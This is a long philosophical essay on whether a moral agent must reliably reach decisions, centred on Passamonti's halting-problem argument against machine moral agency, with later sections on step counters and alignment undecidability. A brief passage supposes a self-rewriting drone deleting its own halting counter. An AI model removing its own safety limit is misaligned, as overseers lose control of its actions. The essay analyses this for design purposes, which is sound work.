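# Whether a moral agent must be able to reach decisions reliably, and what this implies for artificial agents

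## What moral agency, deciding and halting mean

A moral agent is a being that can take right and wrong into account when it acts and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Most people do not count toddlers or dogs as moral agents, although both can act. Philosophers disagree about companies and computers. Some philosophers hold that a moral agent must also be able to reach a decision in all relevant circumstances. This claim, the decision condition, is about whether a being reaches a decision at all, not whether it chooses well. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) combined this condition with a theorem about computer programs to argue that a certain class of machines cannot be moral agents.

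### Moral agents and moral recipients

Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, distinguishes moral agents from moral recipients. Moral agents have duties and are accountable for at least some of their conduct, so it makes sense to praise or blame them. Moral recipients are those whom agents owe consideration for their own sakes. A newborn baby is a recipient but not an agent. Nobody blames a baby for crying at night, yet people outside philosophy generally give infants the same high moral status as adults, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. A car is neither an agent nor a recipient. In an example from *Moral status*, someone who wrecks a car may wrong its owner but does not wrong the car.

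How far moral agents and the recipients of moral consideration overlap depends on one's moral theory. Haksar explains that for Kantians the two groups are the same, namely persons, and cruelty to animals is wrong only because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians believe that every being with feelings is owed consideration, so for them many recipients are not agents. The decision condition applies only to agents, so a machine that fails it might still be owed consideration.

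Definitions of a moral agent also vary, and *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) compares several. Haksar's makes accountability central, while the philosopher Gary Watson's describes beings that can "to a significant extent, act effectively and competently in moral matters". Semler defines a moral agent as a being that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. The choice of definition affects whether a moral agent must be able to reach decisions reliably. A being that can hardly ever decide looks incompetent in moral matters almost by definition, but it is less obvious that it stops being accountable, since it might be accountable for its indecision too.

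Responsibility in this sense is more than causation. *Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. The entry also describes a distinction that the philosopher P. F. Strawson drew in 1962, between what Watson later called "excuses" and "exemptions". An excuse applies to a particular act, and the person remains a responsible agent. An exemption applies to the being itself, such as a very young child, because nobody can reasonably demand better of it. The decision condition concerns exemption, since a being that fails it is not a moral agent. A person who fails to decide on one occasion may have an excuse or may be to blame.

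### The usual conditions, and a disputed one

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, reports that philosophers generally accept two capacities as necessary and together sufficient for moral agency: the capacity to choose one's acts freely, and knowledge of right and wrong. Free choice requires control, so if someone injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly furious, the man does not freely choose what he then does. To know right from wrong, an agent must have moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles, recognize the facts that make a principle relevant, and be able to apply it to clear cases. Philosophers also dispute how much of this the agent must have in mind when acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes views that range from requiring full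 awareness that the act is wrong to requiring only the capacity to be aware of what makes it wrong.

Semler's list has four items: the capacity for action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Toddlers can act but lack moral concepts. To illustrate responsiveness to moral reasons, suppose Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury matters morally, treat it as a reason against the short path, and let that reason guide what he does, so that he would have decided differently if he had seen different reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who give the most influential account of this responsiveness, require only an understandable pattern of sensitivity to reasons, which an agent can show while missing some reasons.

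Neither Himma nor Semler lists the ability to reach decisions as a separate condition for moral agency. It fits most naturally under control, because an agent whose reasons guide its decisions must presumably make some decisions, though it doesn't follow how many.

Consciousness is the condition for moral agency that philosophers dispute. The relevant kind is phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experiences such as pain. Himma argues that accountability makes sense only for conscious beings, since praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because, she argues, without feeling they are neither autonomous nor responsive to reasons. Semler replies that all four capacities she lists can exist without phenomenal consciousness. A being could know that others hate pain,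 count this as a reason against causing it, and act on that reason without ever having felt pain. The decision condition does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, since whether a being is conscious does not settle whether it can reliably reach decisions.

### Judging, deciding and acting

In everyday speech, "she decided" can mean that she reached a view or that she formed a plan. Holton (2009), in *Free Will V*, distinguishes the two within a sequence of four stages. An agent deliberates by weighing the options and their consequences, decides *that* one option is best, decides *to* take it, and then acts. The second stage is a judgment and produces a belief, while the third produces an intention. The decision condition concerns only the third stage, in which the agent settles what to do. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, quotes Alfred Mele's view that to decide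 to do something is "to form—actively—an intention" to do it. A minority of philosophers, including Galen Strawson, think that most decisions are closer to reflexes that happen to us, but even on this view a decision settles what to do.

Any of these stages can occur without the next. Someone may judge that she ought to apologise but decide not to, which philosophers call akrasia. Someone may decide to apologise but find that the other person has left. People can also skip stages. Holton argues that people very often choose without judging which option is best, because they do not have time to work it out. And much behaviour, such as driving home on a familiar road, involves no decision because the question of what to do never comes up.

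An agent can also decide to wait. Shepherd describes the basketball player Magic Johnson with an open shot, a little far from the basket, and six seconds left in a 1987 finals game. Johnson decided not to shoot, and took his shot four seconds later from much closer. During those four seconds, a spectator could have wrongly thought he was undecided.

### Wrong, late and missing decisions

Suppose a woman walking past a pond sees a child struggling in deep water. She can swim out, throw a nearby lifebelt, or run to the road for help. If she runs to the road when the lifebelt would obviously have worked, she has made the wrong decision. If she throws the lifebelt after two minutes of wondering whether she swims well enough, and the child has already gone under, she has made the right decision too late. If she is still comparing the options when an ambulance crew arrives, she has made no decision.

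From the far bank, this last woman looks the same as one who has coldly decided to do nothing, because both stand still while the child drowns. The default action is what happens when no new decision comes in time. For a person on a bank, it is usually to stay where she is. For a car at speed or an aircraft on a set course, it is to keep going, which can do far more harm.

Late and missing decisions are also hard to tell apart from outside. The woman might have needed one more minute, or she might have gone round the same three options for ever. Deliberation that goes on without ever producing a decision is called non-termination, and no amount of watching is enough by itself to show it. People, including engineers, guard against both failures with a cut-off, which is a fixed limit after which deliberation stops and a set action follows. For example, the woman might resolve to throw the belt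 if she has not made up her mind by the count of five.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and halting

An algorithm, such as long division, is a set of step-by-step rules for solving a problem, explicit enough that someone could follow them without understanding why they work. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made the idea exact with an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into cells that are blank or hold a symbol, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table of rules fully determines what it does by giving, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. Turing wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could settle every question of a certain kind in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that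 this question required a formal notion of "effective procedure", which the machines provided. Given enough tape, a Turing machine can compute whatever an ordinary computer can, but the model describes only what can be computed, however long it takes.

A machine halts when its rules make it stop. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero halts, while one that keeps adding one to a number never does. It can be harder to tell whether a program halts if it tests 1, 2, 3 and so on for some rare property and stops at the first number that has it. This program halts if such a number exists and otherwise runs forever, but until it halts, its behaviour looks the same in both cases.

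The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem decidable if a single algorithm always halts with the correct answer for every instance. Whether a number is prime is decidable, because an algorithm can try every smaller divisor. The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no such algorithm exists. These terms describe a whole problem rather than a single instance. For one particular program and input, the answer is either yes or no, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right about that case, though both are useless as general methods.

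*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) notes that Turing proved the undecidability of other problems, including whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which translates easily into the halting problem. Textbooks are therefore not quite accurate when they credit the halting result to his 1936 paper, as they usually do. According to *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021), the problem's name, and apparently its first statement, come from a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

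"Decidable" describes whether some algorithm can correctly answer every case of a question, not whether someone can make up their mind. A person facing an undecidable question can still choose what to do, and a programming mistake can leave a machine stuck on a decidable one.

### Machines with ethics built in, and machines that reason about it

The term "ethical machines" covers very different devices. James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sorts them by how ethics enters into what they do. Ethical impact agents merely have consequences that matter morally, as a digital watch does if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety. For example, a cockpit alarm warns the pilot when the ground is near, and a cash machine limits daily withdrawals. Explicit ethical agents identify ethical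 information, apply general principles to varied situations and resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents, of which normal adults are the prime example, also have consciousness, intentionality (their mental states are about things) and free will.

An alarm that sounds whenever something heavy falls into a swimming pool is an implicit ethical machine. A rescue robot that has to work out which of two drowning swimmers to reach first would be an explicit one. The decision condition applies mainly to explicit ethical machines, since the alarm has nothing to decide. Moor thinks research should aim for explicit machines. He does not require them to be conscious, because a chess program plays well without consciousness.

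Such a machine can get its principles in two basic ways. In the top-down approach, programmers write them in as rules. In the bottom-up approach, the machine infers them from data, such as many labelled examples of human conduct. Hybrids combine the two. Passamonti collects familiar weaknesses of each approach from earlier work. General rules tend to be so broad that people can argue about how they apply, and with learning it is hard to say exactly what the machine should optimise. He adds that nobody can predict how a bottom-up machine will behave in a new situation by examining what it has learned. His argument concerns explicit machines with bottom-up principles, and he leaves the question open for other kinds.

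### Three versions of the decision condition

"Must be able to reach a decision" can mean a guarantee, a good record or a general ability. Let c be a relevant circumstance, one in which the being faces a moral question about what to do. Let T(c) be the time available, and let t(c) be the time the being takes to settle what to do, with t(c) infinite if it never does.

The strict version requires t(c) ≤ T(c) for every relevant c. Passamonti states roughly this version, saying that a moral agent must decide "consistently, in all circumstances and within the required time constraints". A being fails this requirement if there is even one possible circumstance in which it would decide late or never, even if it has always decided in time so far.

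The reliable version requires t(c) ≤ T(c) in a large enough share of relevant circumstances. To apply it, someone has to choose that share, which circumstances count, and how much weight each gets, since a machine might do well on common cases and badly on rare emergencies. A being fails this version when its rate of timely decisions is below the required share, so a single late decision isn't enough to show that it fails.

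The capacity version requires a being to have the general power to decide, but not to reach decisions at any particular rate. If panic or a drug blocks that power on some occasion, the being still has it, just as a swimmer with a cramp is still someone who can swim. Philosophers of responsibility already distinguish the powers that make someone a responsible agent from particular exercises of them. A long run of unexplained failures would be evidence that the power is missing.

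None of the three versions requires an agent's decisions to be good. Someone who tossed a coin over every moral question and acted on the result would satisfy even the strict version, so the condition can be at most necessary for moral agency, and Passamonti claims no more than that. The woman who was still comparing her options when the ambulance came fails the strict version because of that one afternoon. Whether she meets the reliable version depends on how reliably she decides in the rest of her life, and she meets the capacity version if shock stopped her at the pond.

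## The argument from the halting problem against machine moral agency

Philosophers who deny that machines can be moral agents usually argue that machines lack consciousness, free will, or something similar. Passamonti argues instead that machines might fail to finish deliberating. His argument, if it succeeds, applies whether or not a machine feels anything.

### From moral problems to yes-or-no questions

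Passamonti first puts moral problems into a form that a program could take as input. An "algorithmic moral question" asks whether an action x has a moral property P, such as whether telling Maria about her brother's illness is permissible, and the answer is yes or no. Once a moral problem is an input, it makes sense to ask whether a program working on it will ever halt.

The format doesn't cover everything that people call moral reasoning. In *What Is Moral Reasoning?*, Saunders (2015) points out that people also reason to conclusions about their own earlier judgments ("I was mistaken to think that war is always wrong") and about general principles. This is a minor limitation, since deciding what to do mostly requires verdicts on actions, and an agent with several options can ask about each in turn.

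More importantly, reaching a verdict is different from making a decision. If the program returns the verdict that telling Maria today and telling her tomorrow are both permissible, the machine still has to choose one. And if the program never returns a verdict, the machine might decide in some other way, as people do when they choose without working out which option is best. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that a machine of this kind can decide only by getting a verdict.

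### Consistency with earlier commitments

Passamonti asks whether machines can reason as people do, and people rarely come to a moral question without prior views. He follows the psychologists Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene, who in 2010 defined moral reasoning as conscious mental activity in which someone "evaluates a moral judgment for its (in)consistency with other moral commitments". These commitments can be general principles or particular judgments. When they are added to the original format, the question becomes whether x has P, given that the answer must be consistent with the commitments C1, C2, …, Cn.

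The constraint can make a question much harder. Suppose Maria's friend has promised Maria's brother to keep his illness secret, but also believes that friends must tell each other serious news. Judging it permissible to tell Maria conflicts with her view of promises, and judging it wrong conflicts with her view of friendship. She has to qualify or drop one of the two commitments, and the change may conflict with something else she believes. In other cases, a reasoner's commitments have no bearing on the action, so both answers are consistent with them and consistency cannot settle the question. A reasoner may need several rounds of reasoning. Passamonti accepts that a Turing machine can in principle reason recursively, feeding earlier conclusions into later ones, but he worries that the rounds might never end.

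People probably don't go through such a check every time they act morally. Saunders groups Paxton and Greene with theorists who think moral reasoning happens only now and then, when people step back from a judgment and ask whether they should endorse it. On this view, most moral judgments never go through the check. Saunders also thinks that treating moral reasoning as reflection on one's own judgments is too narrow, because people can also reason their way to a first judgment about an action.

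Greene's wider dual-process model of moral judgment suggests something similar. *On the Wrong Track* describes it as the view that automatic processing generates deontological judgments (roughly, those that rest on duties and prohibitions) while controlled processing generates utilitarian ones. If that is right, someone who recoils from killing civilians typically reaches this judgment quickly, without a long deliberation that might never end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* adds that explicit moral reasoning is not always needed and may be a mistake in an emergency. It also reports that people's judgments about hypothetical cases vary with the order in which they meet them, and that even professional philosophers are prone to this. So ordinary moral agents often act without checking their judgments for consistency, and often aren't consistent. A machine that had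 to complete a consistency check before every act would face a stricter test than people do.

### The Moral Checking Machine

Passamonti holds the strict version of the decision condition, so a machine's good record so far is not enough. Someone would have to know in advance that the machine will answer.

Passamonti uses the name Moral Checking Machine for an imagined device that would examine a moral machine and a moral question and determine whether the machine will ever reach an answer. If such a device existed, an operator could use it to check each question first and give a person any question that the moral machine would never answer.

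No Moral Checking Machine can be right about every possible moral machine and every question. Restricting it to moral machines, rather than all programs, doesn't help. Given any program, we can build a moral machine that responds to a moral question by first running that program and then answering "permissible". This machine gives an answer exactly when the program halts. A perfect Moral Checking Machine could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

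### The argument in steps

In its strongest form, the argument is roughly this:

1. Any moral question about what to do can take the form "does action x have moral property P?", with the agent's prior commitments constraining the answer.
2. A moral agent must be able to settle such questions, and so decide what to do, in all relevant circumstances and within the time available.
3. An explicit ethical machine with bottom-up principles can decide only by running a program that answers these questions.
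4. No algorithm can determine, for every such program and every question, whether the program will halt. A Moral Checking Machine is therefore impossible.
5. Nobody can establish that this particular machine always halts by examining its principles, because it inferred them from data and people cannot read off from them how it will behave.
6. So nobody can guarantee that the machine will reach a decision in all relevant circumstances.
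7. So the machine is not a moral agent.

The premise about examining the machine's principles matters because Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but programmers often prove that one particular program halts. Without the premise, a defender of machine moral agency could produce such a proof for the machine in question. Passamonti's view that bottom-up machines are unpredictable in new situations seems like the best link between a theorem about all programs and a conclusion about one machine. It still leaves a logical gap, because a machine may always halt even if nobody can prove that it will.

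### The drone and the human shields

Passamonti illustrates the argument with a military drone. The drone has an order to strike a target, and its moral judgments must be consistent with three prior commitments, C1, C2 and C3. Then civilians appear as human shields for the target. The drone must now decide whether the strike is permissible given these civilians and all three commitments. It begins to deliberate but does not finish. Since nothing has cancelled the earlier order, the drone strikes.

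A made-up set of three commitments, simpler than a real drone's and not Passamonti's own, shows how deliberation could go on forever. Suppose the drone has learned to carry out orders, to spare civilians, and to protect friendly soldiers whom the target threatens. It has also learned from examples that sparing civilians outweighs carrying out orders, protecting soldiers outweighs sparing civilians, and carrying out orders outweighs protecting soldiers (armies do order soldiers into danger). Each comparison could look sensible by itself. To resolve a conflict, the drone starts with one commitment, moves to whichever commitment outweighs it, and stops when it reaches one that nothing outweighs. No such commitment exists, so the drone goes from orders to civilians to soldiers and back to orders, and never stops.

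An engineer could catch this loop fairly easily, since the drone keeps returning to a point it has already reached. A search that never repeats, such as one through ever more remote consequences of the strike, would be harder to catch. Turing's theorem does not imply that a given drone will get stuck on a given question. To show what could happen, Passamonti supposes that this one does.

### How much depends on the default action

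The case is disturbing largely because the drone strikes by default. Suppose instead that the drone needs a fresh confirmation before it fires. The same civilians appear and again its deliberation never ends, so the drone circles until its fuel runs low and then flies home. It fails the strict version of the decision condition just as clearly, but hardly anyone would see its indecision as a moral catastrophe.

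Now suppose the drone judges the civilian deaths acceptable and quickly decides to strike. On this occasion it meets the decision condition. The civilians are no better off than in Passamonti's version, and many people would think this drone worse than the undecided one. So the harm in the original case comes from the strike, and a drone can strike with or without reaching a decision.

Indecision can still do harm. If the target is a lorry full of explosives on its way to a crowded market, a drone that holds fire while it deliberates lets the lorry arrive. No single default action is safe in every situation, so it matters that machines decide in time. This is a reason not to rely on an indecisive machine for certain jobs, but Passamonti's conclusion is about what kind of being the machine is. People also choose the default. In his case, a commander gave the order and a designer let it stand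 while the drone was still deliberating. Weapons rules can address that sort of choice. A reader who finds the outcome appalling may be reacting more to that choice than to whether the drone is a moral agent.

The drone also differs from the woman at the pond, who had never settled what to do and was still comparing her options when the ambulance came. The order had settled what the drone would do, but new facts reopened the question, and the drone failed to reconsider in time. People fail in this way too. A man driving to work may wonder whether he left the stove on, and still be wondering when he parks. He decided to drive to work, but he never decided whether to turn back. It seems right to count this as a missing decision, since otherwise an agent could satisfy the condition by deciding everything once and ignoring whatever happened later. But the phrase "unable to decide" makes this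 failure sound much less ordinary than it is.

### Which machines the argument covers

The halting theorem does not explain why Passamonti limits his conclusion to machines with bottom-up principles and leaves open whether it applies to those with top-down ones. The theorem covers all programs, learned or handwritten, and a programmer can easily write rules that keep a machine running forever. The restriction makes more sense if the difficulty lies in examining what a machine has learned, since people can at least read rules they wrote themselves. Even then, they cannot always tell from reading a program whether it halts, for example when it searches for a number with some rare property.

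The boundaries of the class are also vague. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepted that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A drone with a built-in rule against firing near hospitals is an implicit ethical agent in this respect. If it can also adjust the rule when the enemy fires from a hospital, it starts to look like an explicit one.

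Moor would accept part of Passamonti's conclusion, because he never thought explicit ethical agents were full ethical agents like normal adults, but he would probably not accept Passamonti's reason for it. Moor considers the objection that a robot would need an algorithm for ethics, and grants for the sake of argument that no algorithm can tell anyone exactly what to do in every situation. He replies that people act ethically without such an algorithm, and asks why a robot couldn't have a procedure equivalent to whatever people use. Computers often find acceptable answers to problems even when they have no way of finding the best answer.

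He also thinks that competence in ethics can be partial. People could evaluate a robot by comparing its decisions with human ones, or by asking it to justify them, and might find that it does well in some kinds of situation and badly in others. His example is the distribution of aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where the human relief effort was "dangerously incompetent" and a robot that did well enough would be an improvement. His point concerns competence rather than full moral agency, but it suggests assessing a robot by how often it makes good decisions, and in which situations. If the robot never reached a decision on one question, that would count against it but would not settle whether it was competent.

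### Replies and related work

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to Passamonti's essay, and recent work on related topics has mostly relied on other considerations. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) is about how people could challenge the moral decisions of machines. Like Passamonti's essay, it uses Moor's category of explicit ethical agents and concludes that they fall short of traditional moral agency. But its reasons are that a moral agent must have a sense of self and be accountable for its actions, and it does not rely on halting.

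The closest earlier work is Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), which Passamonti cites. Stenseke studied how much computation various ethical theories require and concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He introduces the halting problem in a footnote. He infers that machines have to trade off the ideal answer against a feasible one, particularly when time is short, as it would be for a self-driving ambulance. This is compatible with an imperfect machine being a moral agent. Stenseke also thinks that limits on computation may constrain human moral thinking, and that philosophers could use these limits to judge how much a theory can reasonably require of the people who follow it.

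In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) treat such limits as common to all finite agents. In their framework, an agent with limited resources must trade off how many beings it takes into account against how thoroughly it reasons about the ways they affect each other. Neither a drone nor a human pilot can think through the situation of each person in a city as carefully as it could for three people in a courtyard. If limited computation prevents perfect moral reasoning in machines, it does so in people too, so Passamonti needs a further reason to treat machines differently.

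### What the argument takes for granted

That further reason is supposed to be that people can always decide. Passamonti says that a human operator in the drone's place always would. He needs something like this, because if human operators sometimes fail to decide, then the strict condition implies that they aren't moral agents either, and most people would sooner give up the condition than accept that. His argument therefore rests on three separate claims:

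- A moral agent must always be able to reach a decision.
- Explicit machines with bottom-up principles cannot guarantee one.
- A human operator would always reach one.

Passamonti argues mainly for the claim about machines and gives the other two little support. He cannot borrow the first of those two from standard accounts of moral agency, such as Himma's and Semler's, because it is not among their conditions. The drone case does not establish it either, since the version with the safer default shows that people can object to the strike without holding any view about what moral agents must be able to do. The natural thought that an agent who freezes in emergencies is not morally competent supports a demand for reliability, but that demand is much weaker than one for a guarantee covering every possible circumstance.

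The claim about human operators is empirical, and Passamonti mostly just asserts it. Saunders says moral reasoning "often, but not always" leads to a conclusion, and can fail to when a question is complicated and there are good reasons on both sides. He is mainly thinking of abstract questions and controversial policies, and an operator under pressure might well decide without reaching a moral conclusion. But if an operator can do that and still count as a moral agent, it is unclear why the drone must finish its consistency check before it can decide.

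"Always decides" is also ambiguous. An operator who stares at the screen until the missile hits has, in one sense, let the strike go ahead. Someone could call this a decision, but by the same standard the drone decided too. If a decision requires actually settling what to do, the operator did not make one. There is no Moral Checking Machine for human operators either, and only evidence about how people behave under time pressure can show how often they fail to decide.

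## What the halting theorem shows about a machine that decides

The proof of the halting theorem is short, and its details matter for Passamonti's argument because they show which failures the theorem guarantees and which it leaves open.

### The proof

Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. This is a program H that takes any program P and any input, and always stops with the correct answer, either "halts" or "runs forever". Since a program is a piece of text, one program can take another as its input, and a program can even take its own text. With H available, it is easy to write a further program, D, which takes a program P and does the following:

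1. Use H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is "halts", go round an empty loop forever.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

Suppose D is run on its own text. If H outputs "halts", D enters the loop and never halts. If H outputs "runs forever", D halts. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so no perfect checker exists.

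Each checker has its own D, because D does the opposite of what one particular checker predicts. A different checker may be right about this D, but it will fail on its own D. People can sometimes tell what D does even when H can't. Suppose H never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without answering. Then H can't answer the question about D, and D, which does nothing until H answers, runs forever. Anyone who knows that H never errs can work this out, and another program could do so by the same steps.

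### From every program to one machine

The halting theorem implies that every program for checking whether other programs halt fails on some program. Passamonti's conclusion that a particular machine may never reach a decision doesn't follow from this, because a machine can always reach a decision even though no checker works on every program.

We can sometimes prove that a program will halt without running it. A program that counts down from ten must halt, because the number gets smaller at every step and the program stops at zero. Programmers prove that much larger programs halt in the same way, by finding some quantity that shrinks with every step and can't shrink forever. These proofs are counterexamples to Passamonti's claim that the only way to find out whether a machine will reach an answer is to run it and see.

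He also describes an undecidable problem as one on which an algorithm "will loop forever", but an algorithm can also fail by giving wrong answers. A program that answers "permissible" to every question always halts, even if the questions are undecidable, but it is wrong about many of them.

Mathematicians have settled the halting question for large collections of machines. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled it for every Turing machine that has five states and two symbols and starts on a blank tape. Removing redundant cases left 181,385,789 machines. Because no universal method is possible, they wrote many partial ones, each able to settle a large family of machines. Thirteen machines could not be settled by any of these methods and needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating loop only after more than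 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the answer by watching it run. The longest-running machine that does halt takes 47,176,870 steps. A complete checker for this collection therefore only has to run a machine for that many steps, because any machine still running after that will never halt.

Slightly larger machines can be much harder. bbchallenge, the online collaboration behind this proof, still listed 608 unsettled six-state machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. There is also a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and proving that the machine runs forever would prove it. So there are small, fully specified machines whose halting is very hard to settle, and a moral machine could in principle be one of them. But we would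 have to learn that by studying the particular machine, because it doesn't follow from the halting theorem.

The strict version of the decision condition requires a machine to halt on every relevant question, not just one. In general this is even harder to check, and even a device that could solve the halting problem couldn't check it for all programs. Software can often check it for particular programs. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) used 2,328 test programs from a competition for tools that determine whether a program halts on every input. Two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored in the range of the best specialised tools. They were much worse at proving their correct answers. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time. A correct answer without a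 proof isn't a guarantee, but the specialised tools show that engineers can hope to get guarantees for the programs they actually use.

### A machine that must sometimes run forever

Passamonti's argument can be repaired for one kind of machine. If no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether a particular machine halts on it, then that machine must run forever on infinitely many inputs.

To see why, suppose instead that M ran forever on only finitely many inputs, say forty. A checker for M could then store a list of those forty inputs and output "runs forever" for any input on the list and "halts" for any other. This checker would always be right, so M's halting would be decidable. Nobody needs to know which inputs are on the list, because decidability requires only that a correct algorithm exists.

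For some machines, no program can tell in every case whether the machine will halt. A universal machine is one example. It can run any program from its description, so a checker for this one machine would solve the halting problem for all programs. If a deliberator can run any program as part of its thinking, has no cut-off, and can be led by moral questions into any calculation, then it never reaches a verdict on infinitely many of those questions. This conclusion is stronger than Passamonti's. He shows at most that nobody can guarantee a decision, whereas this deliberator certainly fails to reach one on some questions, and so fails the strict version.

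The deliberator might still satisfy the reliable version of the requirement. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but they make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers, and the questions on which the deliberator fails could be just as rare. Many of those questions would also be far too long for anyone to ask.

A machine can run forever on infinitely many inputs even though it is easy to predict when it will halt. One example is a machine that loops on every odd number and halts on every even number. The drone that cycles endlessly through its three commitments has an ordinary fault of this kind.

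Recursion doesn't require a universal machine. Even if Passamonti is right that moral reasoning has to be recursive and that universal machines can reason this way, a moral agent may not have to be a universal deliberator with no cut-off. Suppose an agent has twenty commitments and may keep or drop each one. A program that tests all 1,048,576 combinations one by one will finish, provided each test does.

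A better reason is that moral problems are so varied that an agent may need to follow almost any line of reasoning. An engineer deciding whether a bridge is safe to open, for example, may have to run whatever calculation the design requires. This seems right, but it supports only the part of the description that says an agent can start any calculation, not the part that says it must finish every one. The engineer can give up on an unfinished simulation and keep the bridge closed. It is hard to see why moral agency would require being unable to stop a calculation, and the repaired argument works only against machines that are unable to stop.

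### Machines that always halt

Designers can build machines that always halt, even ones whose learned principles nobody can read. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They mainly discuss alignment, which is roughly whether an AI system does what its designers intend. No algorithm can settle this for every possible system, for reasons closely related to the halting theorem. They conclude that designers should stop trying to check arbitrary systems and instead build systems from parts with known properties, and the property they most want to guarantee is that the system halts.

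The argument starts with an ordinary neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. It turns an input into an output through layers of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. The number of operations is fixed and each takes a finite time, so a single pass through the network always ends. Training changes the numbers that the network multiplies by, but not how many multiplications it does. Someone can therefore prove that the pass ends without understanding anything the network has learned.

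The guarantee no longer holds when the network runs in an open-ended loop. A language model makes one pass for each small piece of text it produces and continues until it produces an end marker, but nothing ensures that it ever will. An agent built from such a model adds an outer loop, in which a program calls the model repeatedly until the model outputs a signal that the task is complete, which may also never happen. Some methods lengthen the loop on purpose. Melo and colleagues describe one that suppresses the signal that the model has finished thinking and adds the word "Wait", so that the model continues reasoning.

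A step counter restores the guarantee by counting passes and, at a set number, forcing the system into a final state that no input can make it leave. If each pass takes a bounded time, the whole process does too. The outer loop needs its own counter, because a limit on each call to the model doesn't limit the number of calls.

Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a reason to stop. Its utility would be U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. They present this as a guarantee of halting, but it is weaker than a counter. A machine that compares stopping with continuing will eventually stop, but one that gets stuck while working out R(s) never makes the comparison. The penalty also limits what the system can do over longer periods, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024)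 acknowledged in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint where they first made the argument.

### The drone with a cut-off

Suppose Passamonti's drone had a step counter that ended its deliberation after 20,000 steps, but was otherwise unchanged. It would still have commitments that it learned from data and that nobody can read. If each step takes at most a thousandth of a second, deliberation ends within twenty seconds. If the civilians appear thirty seconds before impact, the drone has at least ten seconds left to turn away. A Moral Checking Machine for this drone is trivial, because it can print "yes, it will stop" in response to every question.

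Whether the drone also decides depends on what happens at the cut-off. If the old order stands, the deliberation has ended without settling anything, so a machine can halt without deciding. If the drone aborts under a rule that its designers wrote, it does something new in response to the civilians, but one could argue that the designers made the decision. If the drone acts on whichever commitment is uppermost when the count runs out, its own deliberation determines what it does, and it is hard to deny that it has decided.

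A decision forced by a cut-off may be a poor one. The drone cycles from obeying orders to sparing civilians to protecting soldiers and back to orders. If it is cut off after 20,000 moves, it has reached protecting soldiers, so it strikes. With a cut-off one move earlier, it would have been at sparing civilians and held its fire. This is little better than tossing a coin, and cut-offs can force wrong answers in less contrived cases too. But the decision condition doesn't require good decisions, so the halting theorem doesn't rule out the drone meeting even the strict version.

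A designer has to put the counter where the drone can't change it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a property of a system that rewrites its own program will survive the next rewriting. For example, a drone that was free to edit all its code might delete the counter. However, the proof assumes a way of rewriting that destroys the property in at least some systems that have it. If no rewriting can change the counter, a drone that always halts will still do so after any rewriting.

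### What a guarantee of halting leaves out

Suppose designers want to allow only programs that always halt, and they draw up an endless list of permitted programs, T1, T2, T3 and so on, which a computer can generate. Each program takes a whole number and returns a whole number. Now define a new program E. Given the number n, E runs the nth program on the list with input n and adds one to the result:

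E(n) = Tn(n) + 1

E always halts, because every program on the list does. But its result differs from T1's on input 1, from T2's on input 2, and so on down the list, so no listed program does what E does. The designers could add E to the list, but the same construction would then produce another program that always halts and isn't on the list. This is called a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal entries of a table with programs down the side and inputs along the top.

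So no programming language can admit only programs that always halt and still express every procedure that always halts. The same limit applies to the approach Melo and colleagues favour, in which designers combine a finite set of safe parts using safe operations. The systems they can build this way can be listed, and the list omits at least one procedure that always halts.

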